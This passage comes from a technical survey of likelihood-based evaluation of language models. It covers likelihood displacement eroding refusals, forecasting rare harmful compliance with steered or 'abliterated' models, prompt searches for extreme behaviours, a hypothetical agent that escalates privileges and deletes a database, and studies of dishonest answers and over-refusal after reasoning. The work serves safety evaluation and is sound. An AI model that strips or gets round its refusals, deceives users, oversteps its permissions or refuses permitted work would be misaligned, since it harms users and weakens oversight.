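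The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs in which the preferred response refused an unsafe request. The training improved the margins as intended, but the model's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a dataset of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop.

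Likelihood displacement is still an active research problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 earlier works on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response toward zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the drop to a few tokens whose likelihood falls sharply, and reports that an added penalty kept the preferred responses about as likely as before. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that displacement can be especially harmful in mathematics, because few of the responses that could gain the lost probability are correct.

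Evaluators can detect displacement by reporting the log-likelihood of each response in the pair as well as the margin between them. If both log-likelihoods fall, probability has moved to responses outside the pair, and evaluators can identify those responses only by sampling from the model.

### How far apart can fixed and generated responses be?

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, gives a general limit on the error from judging fixed responses instead of generated ones. Let ℓ(x, y) be a loss between 0 and $L_{\max}$ that measures how bad response y to prompt x is. Let P be the distribution of prompts together with the model's own responses, and Q the distribution of the same prompts with responses from a fixed dataset. The average loss is $R_{\text{gen}}$ under P and $R_{\text{fixed}}$ under Q. Then

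$$|R_{\text{gen}} - R_{\text{fixed}}| \le 2 L_{\max}\, \mathrm{TV}(P, Q),$$

where TV is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{x, y} |P(x, y) - Q(x, y)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no responses in common.

The limit is correct but rarely useful. Both averages lie between 0 and $L_{\max}$, so they can never differ by more than $L_{\max}$. The right side reaches that value when the distance is ½, so the inequality gives no information at larger distances. The factor of 2 is unnecessary because the loss is never negative, but dropping it does not help much with long responses. A dataset typically has one or two responses per prompt, and the model might give each a probability of $10^{-50}$, which makes the distance almost exactly 1.

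The limit can be loose even for short responses, as the coding assistant example shows. Suppose a dataset contains "No, I did not run them." and "Yes, all tests pass." in equal numbers, and the loss is 1 for a false response and 0 for a true one. The average loss in the dataset is 0.50. The assistant's average loss is between 0.51 and 0.71, depending on the unlisted responses, so the true gap is at most 0.21. The distance is 0.57, so the limit is 1.14, although two rates can't differ by more than 1.

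The loss on fixed responses, as Razeghi defines it, also does not depend on the model, because the prompts and responses stay the same when the model changes. Margins are better in this respect because they use the model's own probabilities, but they still leave out any response that is not in the dataset. Razeghi's examples include asking the user a clarifying question, refusing, and offering a limited answer. The model might actually do any of these.

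### Rising likelihoods as an early warning

In 2022, Ethan Perez proposed using likelihoods to anticipate dangerous behavior in future models. On seven tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, accuracy stayed low as models grew and then jumped at a certain size. But the log-likelihood of the correct answers, measured per character, rose smoothly before the jump. Perez suggested also measuring the likelihood of text that shows deception, power-seeking or awareness of being an AI. If it rises from one model size to the next, developers could take that as a warning and test remedies before any model produces such text on its own.

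A smooth rise in the probability of each correct token can produce a jump in the success rate if success requires getting many tokens right. This can happen, for example, when a correct answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each the same probability.

| Probability per token | Log-likelihood per token | Probability of the whole answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | −0.22 | 1% |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 12% |
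| 0.95 | −0.05 | 36% |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 82% |

One commenter on the proposal asked what likelihood would mark the coming jump and how anyone could know it in advance. The commenter also objected that Perez had shown smoothly rising likelihoods only for tasks where accuracy jumped. If likelihoods also rise smoothly on tasks where accuracy stays flat, a rise doesn't show whether accuracy will jump. Perez replied that the trend could indicate whether a behavior would eventually appear, but not when. The commenter answered that the evidence didn't support this either, since nobody had checked the tasks where accuracy stayed flat.

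A defender of the basic idea answered that the timing of the jumps depends on measurable things, such as the definition of success, the length of the answers and how much the logits vary. The defender expected that researchers could predict the large models' jumps from the small models' results alone, and suggested testing this. The defender also agreed that smooth curves were much weaker evidence than such predictions.

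Another objection was that larger models are better at writing coherent text of every kind, including dangerous text. Let C be the set of coherent responses and B the dangerous ones among them. Then

$$\log p(B \mid x) = \log p(C \mid x) + \log p(B \mid C, x).$$

The likelihood of a dangerous response can rise just because the model has become more coherent, even if the share of its coherent responses that are dangerous stays the same. The commenter cited a case in which the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers both rose with scale, and separated only after training passed about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Until then, the trend in the wrong answers would have been misleading.

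A likelihood that stays flat as models get larger doesn't show that larger models are safe either. On a BIG-Bench task called Web of Lies, models of every size scored about 50% with the standard prompt, the same as guessing. When the prompt had them reason first, scores rose from about 45% for small models to nearly 100% for large ones. Perez agreed that a flat trend is only weak evidence of safety, because the model might express the behavior in different text from what was scored.

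Commenters also debated whether the changes inside a model are smooth. Networks sometimes learn a skill suddenly during training while their overall loss barely changes. The reply was that likelihoods for the right set of examples would reveal the change. That may be true, but an evaluator has to choose the examples before knowing which skill is about to appear.

Later work supports part of Perez's case. The likelihood-based scores that Heineman and colleagues tested usually made it easier to predict large models' benchmark results from those of small models. But in Hangya and colleagues' trivia tests, the correct answer's rank against wrong answers tracked the accuracy of models' written answers much better than the correct answer's likelihood alone, which is closer to what Perez had plotted. Comparing against wrong answers removes much of the effect of general improvement in predicting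 text, which was the concern behind the coherence objection.

Both of these studies tested knowledge and skills. The closest test for harmful behavior is Nadaf's, which varied the training data instead of the model's size. In that test, watching for rising likelihoods would have flagged the model trained on harmless data.

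## Can likelihoods measure behaviors too rare to sample?

A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 responses has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100,000 rollouts. With N rollouts, the relative error in a rate p is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so measuring this behavior's rate to within 10% takes about 10 million rollouts. For a rate of one in a billion, it takes about 100 billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. After 2,000 rollouts without the behavior, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.15%, but the rate could still be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

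Likelihoods can help measure behaviors too rare to sample directly. The evaluator samples from a different model that misbehaves often, then uses likelihoods to work out how often the original model would have given the same responses. This has cut the number of rollouts needed by a factor of ten or twenty for harmful replies, and by far more for simple events such as the appearance of one word. The estimates can be badly wrong if the two models misbehave in different ways.

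### Rare prompts and rare responses

If users send prompt x with probability π(x), the overall rate of a behavior is

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\, p(S \mid x),$$

where $p(S \mid x)$ is the behavior probability for that prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the prompt's elicitation probability. An overall rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million triggers the behavior every time. It could also mean that every prompt triggers it with probability one in a million. In the first case, sampling one ordinary prompt forever would never reveal the behavior, and in the second, searching for unusual prompts would be a waste of effort. Most methods that use the likelihoods of whole responses keep the prompt fixed and look for unusual responses to it.

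### Borrowing responses from a less safe model

Let q be the probabilities under a variant of the model that shows the behavior often. Multiplying and dividing each term of the behavior probability by q changes nothing:

$$p(S \mid x) = \sum_{y \in S} p(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \in S} q(y \mid x)\, \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

The right side is an average over responses drawn from the variant. A response that shows the behavior counts as its weight, $w(y) = p(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$, and any other response counts as zero. With n responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the variant, the estimate is therefore

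$$\hat{p}(S \mid x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \in S]\, w(y_i).$$

This is importance sampling. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 responses from the variant, 200 of them show the behavior, and those 200 have a mean weight of 0.00005. The estimated rate of the behavior in the original model is 200 × 0.00005 / 1,000, or 0.00001. At that rate, an evaluator who drew 1,000 responses from the original model would have a 99% chance of seeing no examples of the behavior.

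Each weight compares two likelihoods of the same text, so any numerical mismatch between the programs that compute them goes straight into the weight.

If the variant can produce every bad response that the original can, the estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. Suppose the original model misbehaves in two ways, form A with probability 0.000004 and form B with probability 0.000006, for a total of 0.00001. The variant writes form A 20% of the time but form B only once in 10,000 responses. Form A has a weight of 0.00002 and form B a weight of 0.06. In 1,000 draws, there is a 90% chance that form B never appears, and the estimate comes out near 0.000004, which is 2.5 times too low. If form B appears once, the estimate jumps to about 0.000064, more than six times too high. When form B doesn't appear, the evaluator would have no warning of the error, because all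 of the roughly 200 observed weights would be the same.

The relative variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat{p}(S)]}{p(S)^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1}{q(S)} \sum_{y \in S} \frac{p_S(y)^2}{q_S(y)} - 1\right],$$

where $p_S(y)$ and $q_S(y)$ are the shares of each model's bad responses that are y. In the example, the relative standard error is about 190%. If the variant wrote the two forms in the same proportions as the original, it would be 6%. Making the variant misbehave more often therefore helps only if it also keeps those proportions roughly right.

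Long responses make this harder, because small differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply.

### Making the variant

Angell and colleagues make their variant by activation steering. They take the difference between the model's average internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add a multiple of it while the model generates. They also have two ways to keep the weights from getting too large. The first is to blend the variant's token probabilities with the original's. If the original has a share α of the blend, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. The second is to have the variant write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, so the later tokens don't affect the weight. The second method probably suits harmful requests well, since the opening words often determine whether the model refuses.

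They tuned these settings on 10% of their 313 harmful requests and then drew 1,000 responses per request. For most requests, the estimate matched one from 10,000 rollouts of the original model. But 10,000 rollouts can't measure rates much below one in 10,000, so this comparison doesn't show whether the method is accurate for rarer behaviors. Across their experiments, which also covered sycophancy and made-up facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

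Steering requires examples of the behavior, which may be hard to find if the behavior is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead train the variant, rewarding it for something that makes the behavior more likely and penalizing it for moving away from the original model. For example, if the behavior is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the reward could be the probability of a delete command. The reward must cover all the main ways the behavior can happen, because training can make the variant less likely to behave in any way the reward leaves out.

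To test this, they needed rare events whose true probabilities they could find out. Their main choice was whether a particular token v appears anywhere in the first L tokens of a response. Its probability is

$$p(v \text{ appears} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \mathbf{1}[v \notin y_{<t}]\right].$$

Every ordinary rollout contributes to this average, even if v never appears in it. If v has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 positions, one rollout gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸. Likelihoods can therefore measure events like this even when they are too rare to sample. This works because the network computes the probability that the next token will complete the event, though it doesn't compute the probability that the next 200 tokens will contain a lie.

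Some tokens appear in only one in 10 million to one in 100 million of GPT-2 Small's 50-token responses. With the trained variants, estimating such a token's probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts took about 1,100 samples, whereas direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training each variant took another 38,400 samples, but the total computation was still hundreds of times less than for direct sampling.

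The method's advantage shrank when the event required three different tokens in any order. It then reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of at most 196, or 11 after counting the training. For the most common of these events, which had a rate of 0.7%, the method used over 100 times more computation than direct sampling. Yang and colleagues present their method as a step toward estimating the risk of catastrophic actions by agents, but they tested it on short text from models with at most about 2.6 billion weights.

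### Following a trend back to the original model

An evaluator can also avoid importance weights by measuring the behavior in models partway between the variant and the original. Pernice and Aranguri do this in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), using Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" version of it, from which somebody has removed the internal direction responsible for refusals. At each token, they mix the two models' logits:

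$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1 - \alpha)\, z_{\text{abliterated}}.$$

The method is to sample at several values of α where the mixed model complies with a harmful request often enough to measure, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extend the line to α = 1, the original model. If the rates were 10%, 1% and 0.1% at α = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the forecast would be 0.01%. The fit leaves out rates above 50%, where the curve flattens.

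They tested their method on HarmBench requests that the original model had refused in 100 out of 100 rollouts. The task was to identify the requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 rollouts. Their method sorted the requests as well as direct sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts. This doesn't show how close the estimated rates were to the true ones. The method also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew from the abliterated model without the blending or switching that Angell and colleagues use.

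No theorem guarantees the straight line. The method would overestimate the risk if compliance fell faster than the line as α approached 1, and underestimate it if compliance fell more slowly.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use likelihoods to get the slope of the line from a single batch. They start with a model before and after training that made some failure rarer, and reverse the change in its token probabilities until the failure is common. In one example, the failure is comparing two secret tokens with a plain equality test, which can leak information through its timing. Let a be the amount of amplification and P(a) the failure rate. Differentiating the sum over failing responses gives

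$$\frac{d}{da} \log P(a) = \sum_{y \in S} \frac{p_a(y \mid x)}{P(a)}\, \frac{d}{da} \log p_a(y \mid x).$$

The slope of the log failure rate is therefore the average slope of the failing responses' log-likelihoods, which the software can compute from token probabilities it already has. In the example, 124 of 1,024 amplified responses (12%) failed, and the trained model was 5.5 units of amplification away. If the slope were 1.7 nats per unit, an invented value, the trained model's failure rate would be 0.12 × $e^{-9.35}$, or about one in 95,000. A 10% error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 2.5.

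Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly, some of which were below one in 10,000. Each batch had 1,024 labeled responses. Choosing the amplification required additional unlabeled responses, so the average total was about 3,600 responses per case for short expressions and 2,700 for longer functions.

They also computed importance-sampling estimates from the same batches. This table shows each estimate divided by the directly measured rate, for five of the twelve targets in which the model wrote whole functions. Coverage is the share of the target model's observed failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures.

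| Failures per 100,000 | Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

The first two rows show the problem with forms A and B in practice. When the amplified model rarely wrote the failures that mattered, importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low in one case and 11 times too high in another. When coverage was nearly complete, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. But an evaluator can measure coverage only by collecting real failures from the target model, which requires the extensive sampling these methods are meant to avoid. The direct rates are also rough, since the one in the second row is based on only five failures.

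### A billion responses to check against

Tests like these are hard to compare because each uses its own models and behaviors. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a common test in *PosteriorBench*. They sampled one billion responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 50 million for each of 20 real user prompts. They used simple text rules to label each response for seven behaviors, such as using profanity, containing a Chinese character or mentioning goblins. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior in which the behavior occurred in between about one in 100,000 and one in ten responses.

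The task is to build a sampler that shows the behavior at least 10% of the time and whose bad responses resemble the original model's. Xun and colleagues measure the resemblance by the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q_S) = \sum_{y \in S} p_S(y) \log \frac{p_S(y)}{q_S(y)},$$

which is zero if the two sets of bad responses have identical distributions. Under mild conditions, an accurate importance-sampling estimate needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(p_S \| q_S)}/q(S)$ draws, and with fewer the estimate will probably be too low. In one example, they used a system prompt to get the model to swear when asked what "get sandbagged" means. The divergence was about 25 nats, which implies at least 70 billion draws. The original model swore about once in 18,000 responses, so direct sampling would have been far cheaper.

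No tested method was faithful and also used little compute. System prompts and steering used little compute, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. The best prompt-based method misestimated rates by an average of 3 to 4.5 nats, a factor of 20 to 90. Steering's success depended on the behavior. Across a larger set of 108 combinations, it always reached the 10% threshold for profanity but never for mentions of goblins.

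Fine-tuning the model on its own rare responses worked better. At the largest budget, about four million runs, the average error was 1.4 nats, or a factor of four. But by then the evaluator had collected a median of 1,221 examples of the behavior from the original model, and counting them would have given the rate to within about 3%. Four families of more elaborate training methods from earlier work were generally no better than fine-tuning.

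These results look worse for steering than those of Angell and colleagues. One likely reason is that getting a model to drop a refusal is easier than getting it to mention goblins the way it naturally would. Blending with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, helped every method Xun and colleagues tried it on. Their accuracy formula also worked well. Among the samplers that needed fewer draws than the 960 available, the median estimate was 7% too low, while most of the others underestimated the rate.

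The benchmark uses a tiny model and responses of at most 50 tokens, which should make the problem easier. Every method did worse on two behaviors in full-length responses, one of which was a model falsely claiming to have a body. The benchmark doesn't cover methods that extrapolate a trend or methods that need a graded measure of how close a response is to the behavior.

### Reaching the behavior in stages

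A graded measure, or a series of milestones, allows the evaluator to break a rare event into more common ones. Suppose an agent can delete a database only after gaining administrator access and then opening the live system. If each step happens in one in 100 of the runs that get that far, the probability of all three is

$$p(F_1)\, p(F_2 \mid F_1)\, p(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2) = 0.01^3,$$

or one in a million. An evaluator could measure each factor with a few thousand runs by restarting from saved runs that had reached the previous step. This is multilevel splitting, which *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, 2026) traces back to 1951 and connects to milestone tests of agents.

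The saved runs must be typical of runs that get that far. If the evaluator writes the starting situations by hand, the agent may act differently in them, and the product no longer estimates the original rate. Multiplying failure rates from separate tests is just as risky. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, they could fail together once in a million times if their failures are independent, or once in 1,000 if the same situations make both fail.

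Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to responses in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their software samples only from the original model, so it doesn't rely on a variant whose failures might take the wrong form. It uses the model's internal activations to identify half-written responses that look more likely to end in the behavior, and regularly shifts effort toward them. In methods of this type, each copy of a half-written response carries part of the original response's weight, so copying doesn't bias the estimate. But if the activations give no early sign of the behavior, the method has little advantage over ordinary sampling.

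### When the prompt is what is rare

Early work on this problem looked for rare prompts. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of English words or Spanish tokens, and asked how often a given token would be the model's most likely next token. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts, and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method for estimating these rates to 65,536 runs of the model.

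Two of the estimators used importance sampling over prompts, with the model's response to each prompt fixed. They sampled words more often if those words raised the target token's logit, then weighted each prompt by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the new one. Another estimator didn't need to find a prompt that produced the target token. It split the network's final activations into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined parts from different prompts, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

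Both kinds beat direct sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the activation method because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a triggering prompt. But the activation method's independence assumption is weak, because the procedure only makes the two parts uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that extreme activations can still tend to occur together or apart, and that in practice the method mostly overestimates the probability of rare events. The paper proposes instead a splitting method whose score levels adapt to the samples.

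Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use splitting on commercial models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method, RareTrap, needs no likelihoods from the model it tests. It generates random prompts using a small open model, keeps the 10% that lead to the most severe responses, and makes small changes to them to find prompts that lead to worse responses. It repeats this until enough responses cross a chosen threshold.

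One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, generates at least 20,000 tokens. Over three successive rounds, the cutoff for the longest 10% of responses rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. About a third of the prompts in the last group passed 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The test took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of independent random prompts would have produced about one such response. GPT-5.4's rate was about one in 76, and in nearly every case its hidden reasoning used up the whole token budget before it wrote anything visible.

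These rates are for token strings that the small model helped choose, and users don't write such prompts. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The method also needs a severity score that rises gradually. Response length provides one, but Xun and colleagues point out that some behaviors are all-or-nothing, such as whether an agent tries to hack a website. Eshra and colleagues found good agreement with direct sampling in four comparisons, but they didn't check their method on much rarer events.

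### From a thousand prompts to a deployment

Jones and colleagues start from prompts like those the deployed model will receive and ask how bad the worst one will be. A test with 1,000 prompts may contain none that reliably triggers a behavior, while 100,000 prompts from the same source contain several. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability p into a score,

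$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and rely on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of probabilities, the line means that

$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-k},$$

where the fit determines the constants C and k. Suppose Q(100) is $10^{-8}$ and Q(1,000) is $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in n. Q(10,000) is then about $10^{-4.5}$ and Q(100,000) about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400.

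They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written prompts for each and several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

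Most of these experiments measured the likelihood of one fixed harmful response, or of one keyword in it, instead of the full probability of the behavior. This measurement takes little compute, which made it practical to check the forecasts on so many prompts, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect how often the model gives useful instructions. Angell and colleagues later combined the two approaches by applying extreme-value theory to their importance-sampling estimates, and they report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new requests.

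A deployment can also produce failures without any especially bad prompt. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the model responds once to each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

With 100,000 prompts at one in a million each, this is already 9.5%.

The extrapolation depends heavily on which prompts are among the top ten, and a small test may contain none from the part of the distribution that matters. It also assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same source. Replayed user conversations come closer to this than model-written prompts do. But if users find a new way around refusals after release, the old prompts give no information about it.

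## What happens when the model reasons before it answers?

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the answer depends on what the trace contains. An evaluator who scores an answer immediately after the prompt measures how likely the model is to give that answer without reasoning. The difference between this likelihood and the model's behavior after reasoning depends heavily on the task. In recent experiments, reasoning rarely changed which tool a model picked or which moral verdict it gave, but on mathematics problems the answer usually changed at least once during the reasoning.

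### The sum over traces

A trace r and the answer a that follows it form one long sequence of tokens, so the chain rule applies to them together. The probability of the answer is therefore a sum over every trace the model could write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r).$$

Each term is the probability of a trace multiplied by the probability of the answer after that trace. Suppose a model answers dishonestly 5% of the time when it has to answer at once. When it reasons first, 80% of its traces lead to a dishonest answer 1% of the time. The other 20%, perhaps because they dwell on how upset the user will be, lead to one 60% of the time. The model is then dishonest in

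$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.128,$$

or 12.8% of its responses.

Scoring the dishonest answer immediately after the prompt gives $p(a \mid x, \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty trace. This is only one term of the sum, and it has almost no weight if the model nearly always reasons. The 5% is a correct likelihood for a situation that users almost never encounter. It doesn't bound the overall rate from above or below. That rate is 12.8% here, but different traces could have brought it down to 1%.

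### Estimating the sum

Nobody can list all the traces, but an evaluator can sample N of them, score the answer after each one and take the average:

$$\hat{p}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(a \mid x, r_i).$$

One trace is not enough. In the example, it would give an estimate of 1% or 60%, and never anything near 12.8%.

The alternative is to let the model finish each response and count the dishonest ones. Scoring is more precise because it removes the randomness in the last step. Write P for $p(a \mid x)$ and $P_r$ for $p(a \mid x, r)$. The variance of one sampled answer splits into two parts:

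$$P(1-P) = \operatorname{Var}_r[P_r] + \mathbb{E}_r[P_r(1-P_r)].$$

Scoring leaves only the first part of the variance, which comes from differences between traces. In the example, both parts are about 0.056, so scoring needs half as many traces for the same precision. With 100 traces, it reduces the standard error from 3.3 percentage points to 2.4. The computation per trace hardly changes, because most of it goes into generating the trace. The evaluator can also score several candidate answers after the same trace with little extra computation.

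Scoring saves the most sampling when every reasoning trace leaves the same small chance of a bad answer. If that chance is one in 10,000, an evaluator can measure it by scoring the bad answer after a single trace, while counting bad answers would take tens of thousands of responses. If instead one trace in 10,000 always leads to the bad answer and the rest never do, scoring doesn't help, because the evaluator has to sample that trace first. Scoring also requires access to the trace, which companies often hide.

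### Models that reason without being asked

Sampling the model's direct answers may not show what it does without reasoning either. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting a direct answer. In the first, they asked the model for its final answer without any working. In the second, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let it add at most 16 tokens.

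The 29 open-weight models often did not follow the request. On school mathematics problems, an average of 43% of the requested answers were longer than 16 tokens, with a range of 0% to 100% across models. About 63% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were long. The prompt affected the forced answers much less, and their average accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings.

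Let w be the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as answers after deliberate reasoning, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

$$\text{gain over requested answers} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{gain over forced answers}.$$

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 79% of a set of competition problems. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 16.0 percentage points over forced answers, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over requested answers. The actual gain was 2.7 points. The approximation failed on questions whose answers were often long names, because a long answer to those questions did not indicate reasoning.

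A likelihood scored immediately after the prompt describes the answer a model gives when it is forced to respond without reasoning first. This likelihood can be correct and still disagree with replies sampled using the instruction "give only the answer", because many of those replies contain reasoning despite the instruction.

### How often reasoning changes a choice

Studies of values and safety often count flips, where the most common answer with reasoning differs from the most common answer without it. The dishonesty example would not count as a flip, because the honest answer remains the most common even though its share falls from 95% to 87.2% and dishonesty more than doubles. A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence that direct scores predict how often a rare behavior occurs.

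*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, such as trolley problems, with reasoning off and on. It sampled three responses per setting and compared the majority verdicts.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
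| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

Some of these flips could be noise, since the three responses within a single setting disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Claude barely reasoned, and Gemini's "off" setting still allowed minimal reasoning. The ethical theory that the models named as their basis changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios, more often than the verdict did.

Survey answers changed more. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as American renters or homeowners of a given political party who were asked about their support for affordable housing near their homes. When the models wrote a short rationale before choosing, their answers differed from their direct ones in 20.6% to 35.3% of comparisons. But each answer was a separate random sample, so some of these differences could be due to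 chance. If a model picks one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two samples will differ 18% of the time even if reasoning has no effect.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured models on ten basic human values and found small average shifts from reasoning, such as +0.056 for hedonism and −0.014 for power. Individual choices may have changed much more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

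The closest experiment to the dishonesty example is in *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026). In one dilemma, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and the employee would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. The researchers scored the letters of the honest and dishonest options right after the dilemma, then again after letting the model reason for up to 64 sentences. Before reasoning, the honest option was more likely about 80% of the time. Reasoning changed some answers in each direction, but it raised the probability of honesty more often than it lowered it. Scores taken before reasoning would therefore usually have overestimated how often these models recommend dishonesty, the opposite of what happens in the invented example. A model may also act differently from what it recommends.

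An evaluator could not easily correct for this with results from another model. Reasoning turned dishonest answers into honest ones on mostly different dilemmas for each model, with an average overlap of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the change may also come from adding the request to reason to the prompt. Yuan and colleagues found that this request could make the honest answer more likely before the model had written any reasoning.

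They also sampled five traces per dilemma. When the first trace led to a dishonest answer, the others often led to an honest one, while honest answers seldom changed, which they take as evidence that dishonest answers are less stable inside the network. But some of this asymmetry would appear anyway. If every trace had a 20% chance of leading to a dishonest answer, 80% of new traces would contradict a dishonest first answer and only 20% would contradict an honest one. Either way, an evaluator who scores the model on a single dishonest trace will often get a misleading estimate.

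Reading a model's reasoning traces is not a substitute for measuring the probabilities it assigns to its possible responses after them. Yuan and colleagues gave another model traces from Gemma 27B, cut off before they revealed the decision. This second model correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the dishonest ones, where guessing would give 50%. After the complete traces, however, Gemma gave its chosen option a probability above 0.9.

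The direction of the error on refusals depends on the model. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested four models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that they might wrongly refuse. Reasoning tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning too compliant, and GPT-OSS-20B too likely to refuse. None of the four consistently improved on both kinds of request. Direct scores would tend to underestimate harmful compliance in the first three models and overestimate it in the fourth.

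Reasoning can also change how an option's position affects a model's choice. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the estimated position bias of Llama 3.1 8B grew from 0.17 to 2.63 when the model explained itself first, and Qwen 3 8B's reversed, from 0.31 to −1.14. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning reduced a bias toward the last option in their dilemmas. A position correction estimated from direct answers may therefore be wrong for answers given after reasoning.

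### When the answer stops changing

If reasoning often leaves the model's choice unchanged, an evaluator might be able to score early in the trace. To find out when answers stop changing, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced the model to answer before the first sentence of its reasoning and again after every sentence. The table shows how often the forced answer stayed the same from start to finish.

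| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking a tool from a list | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
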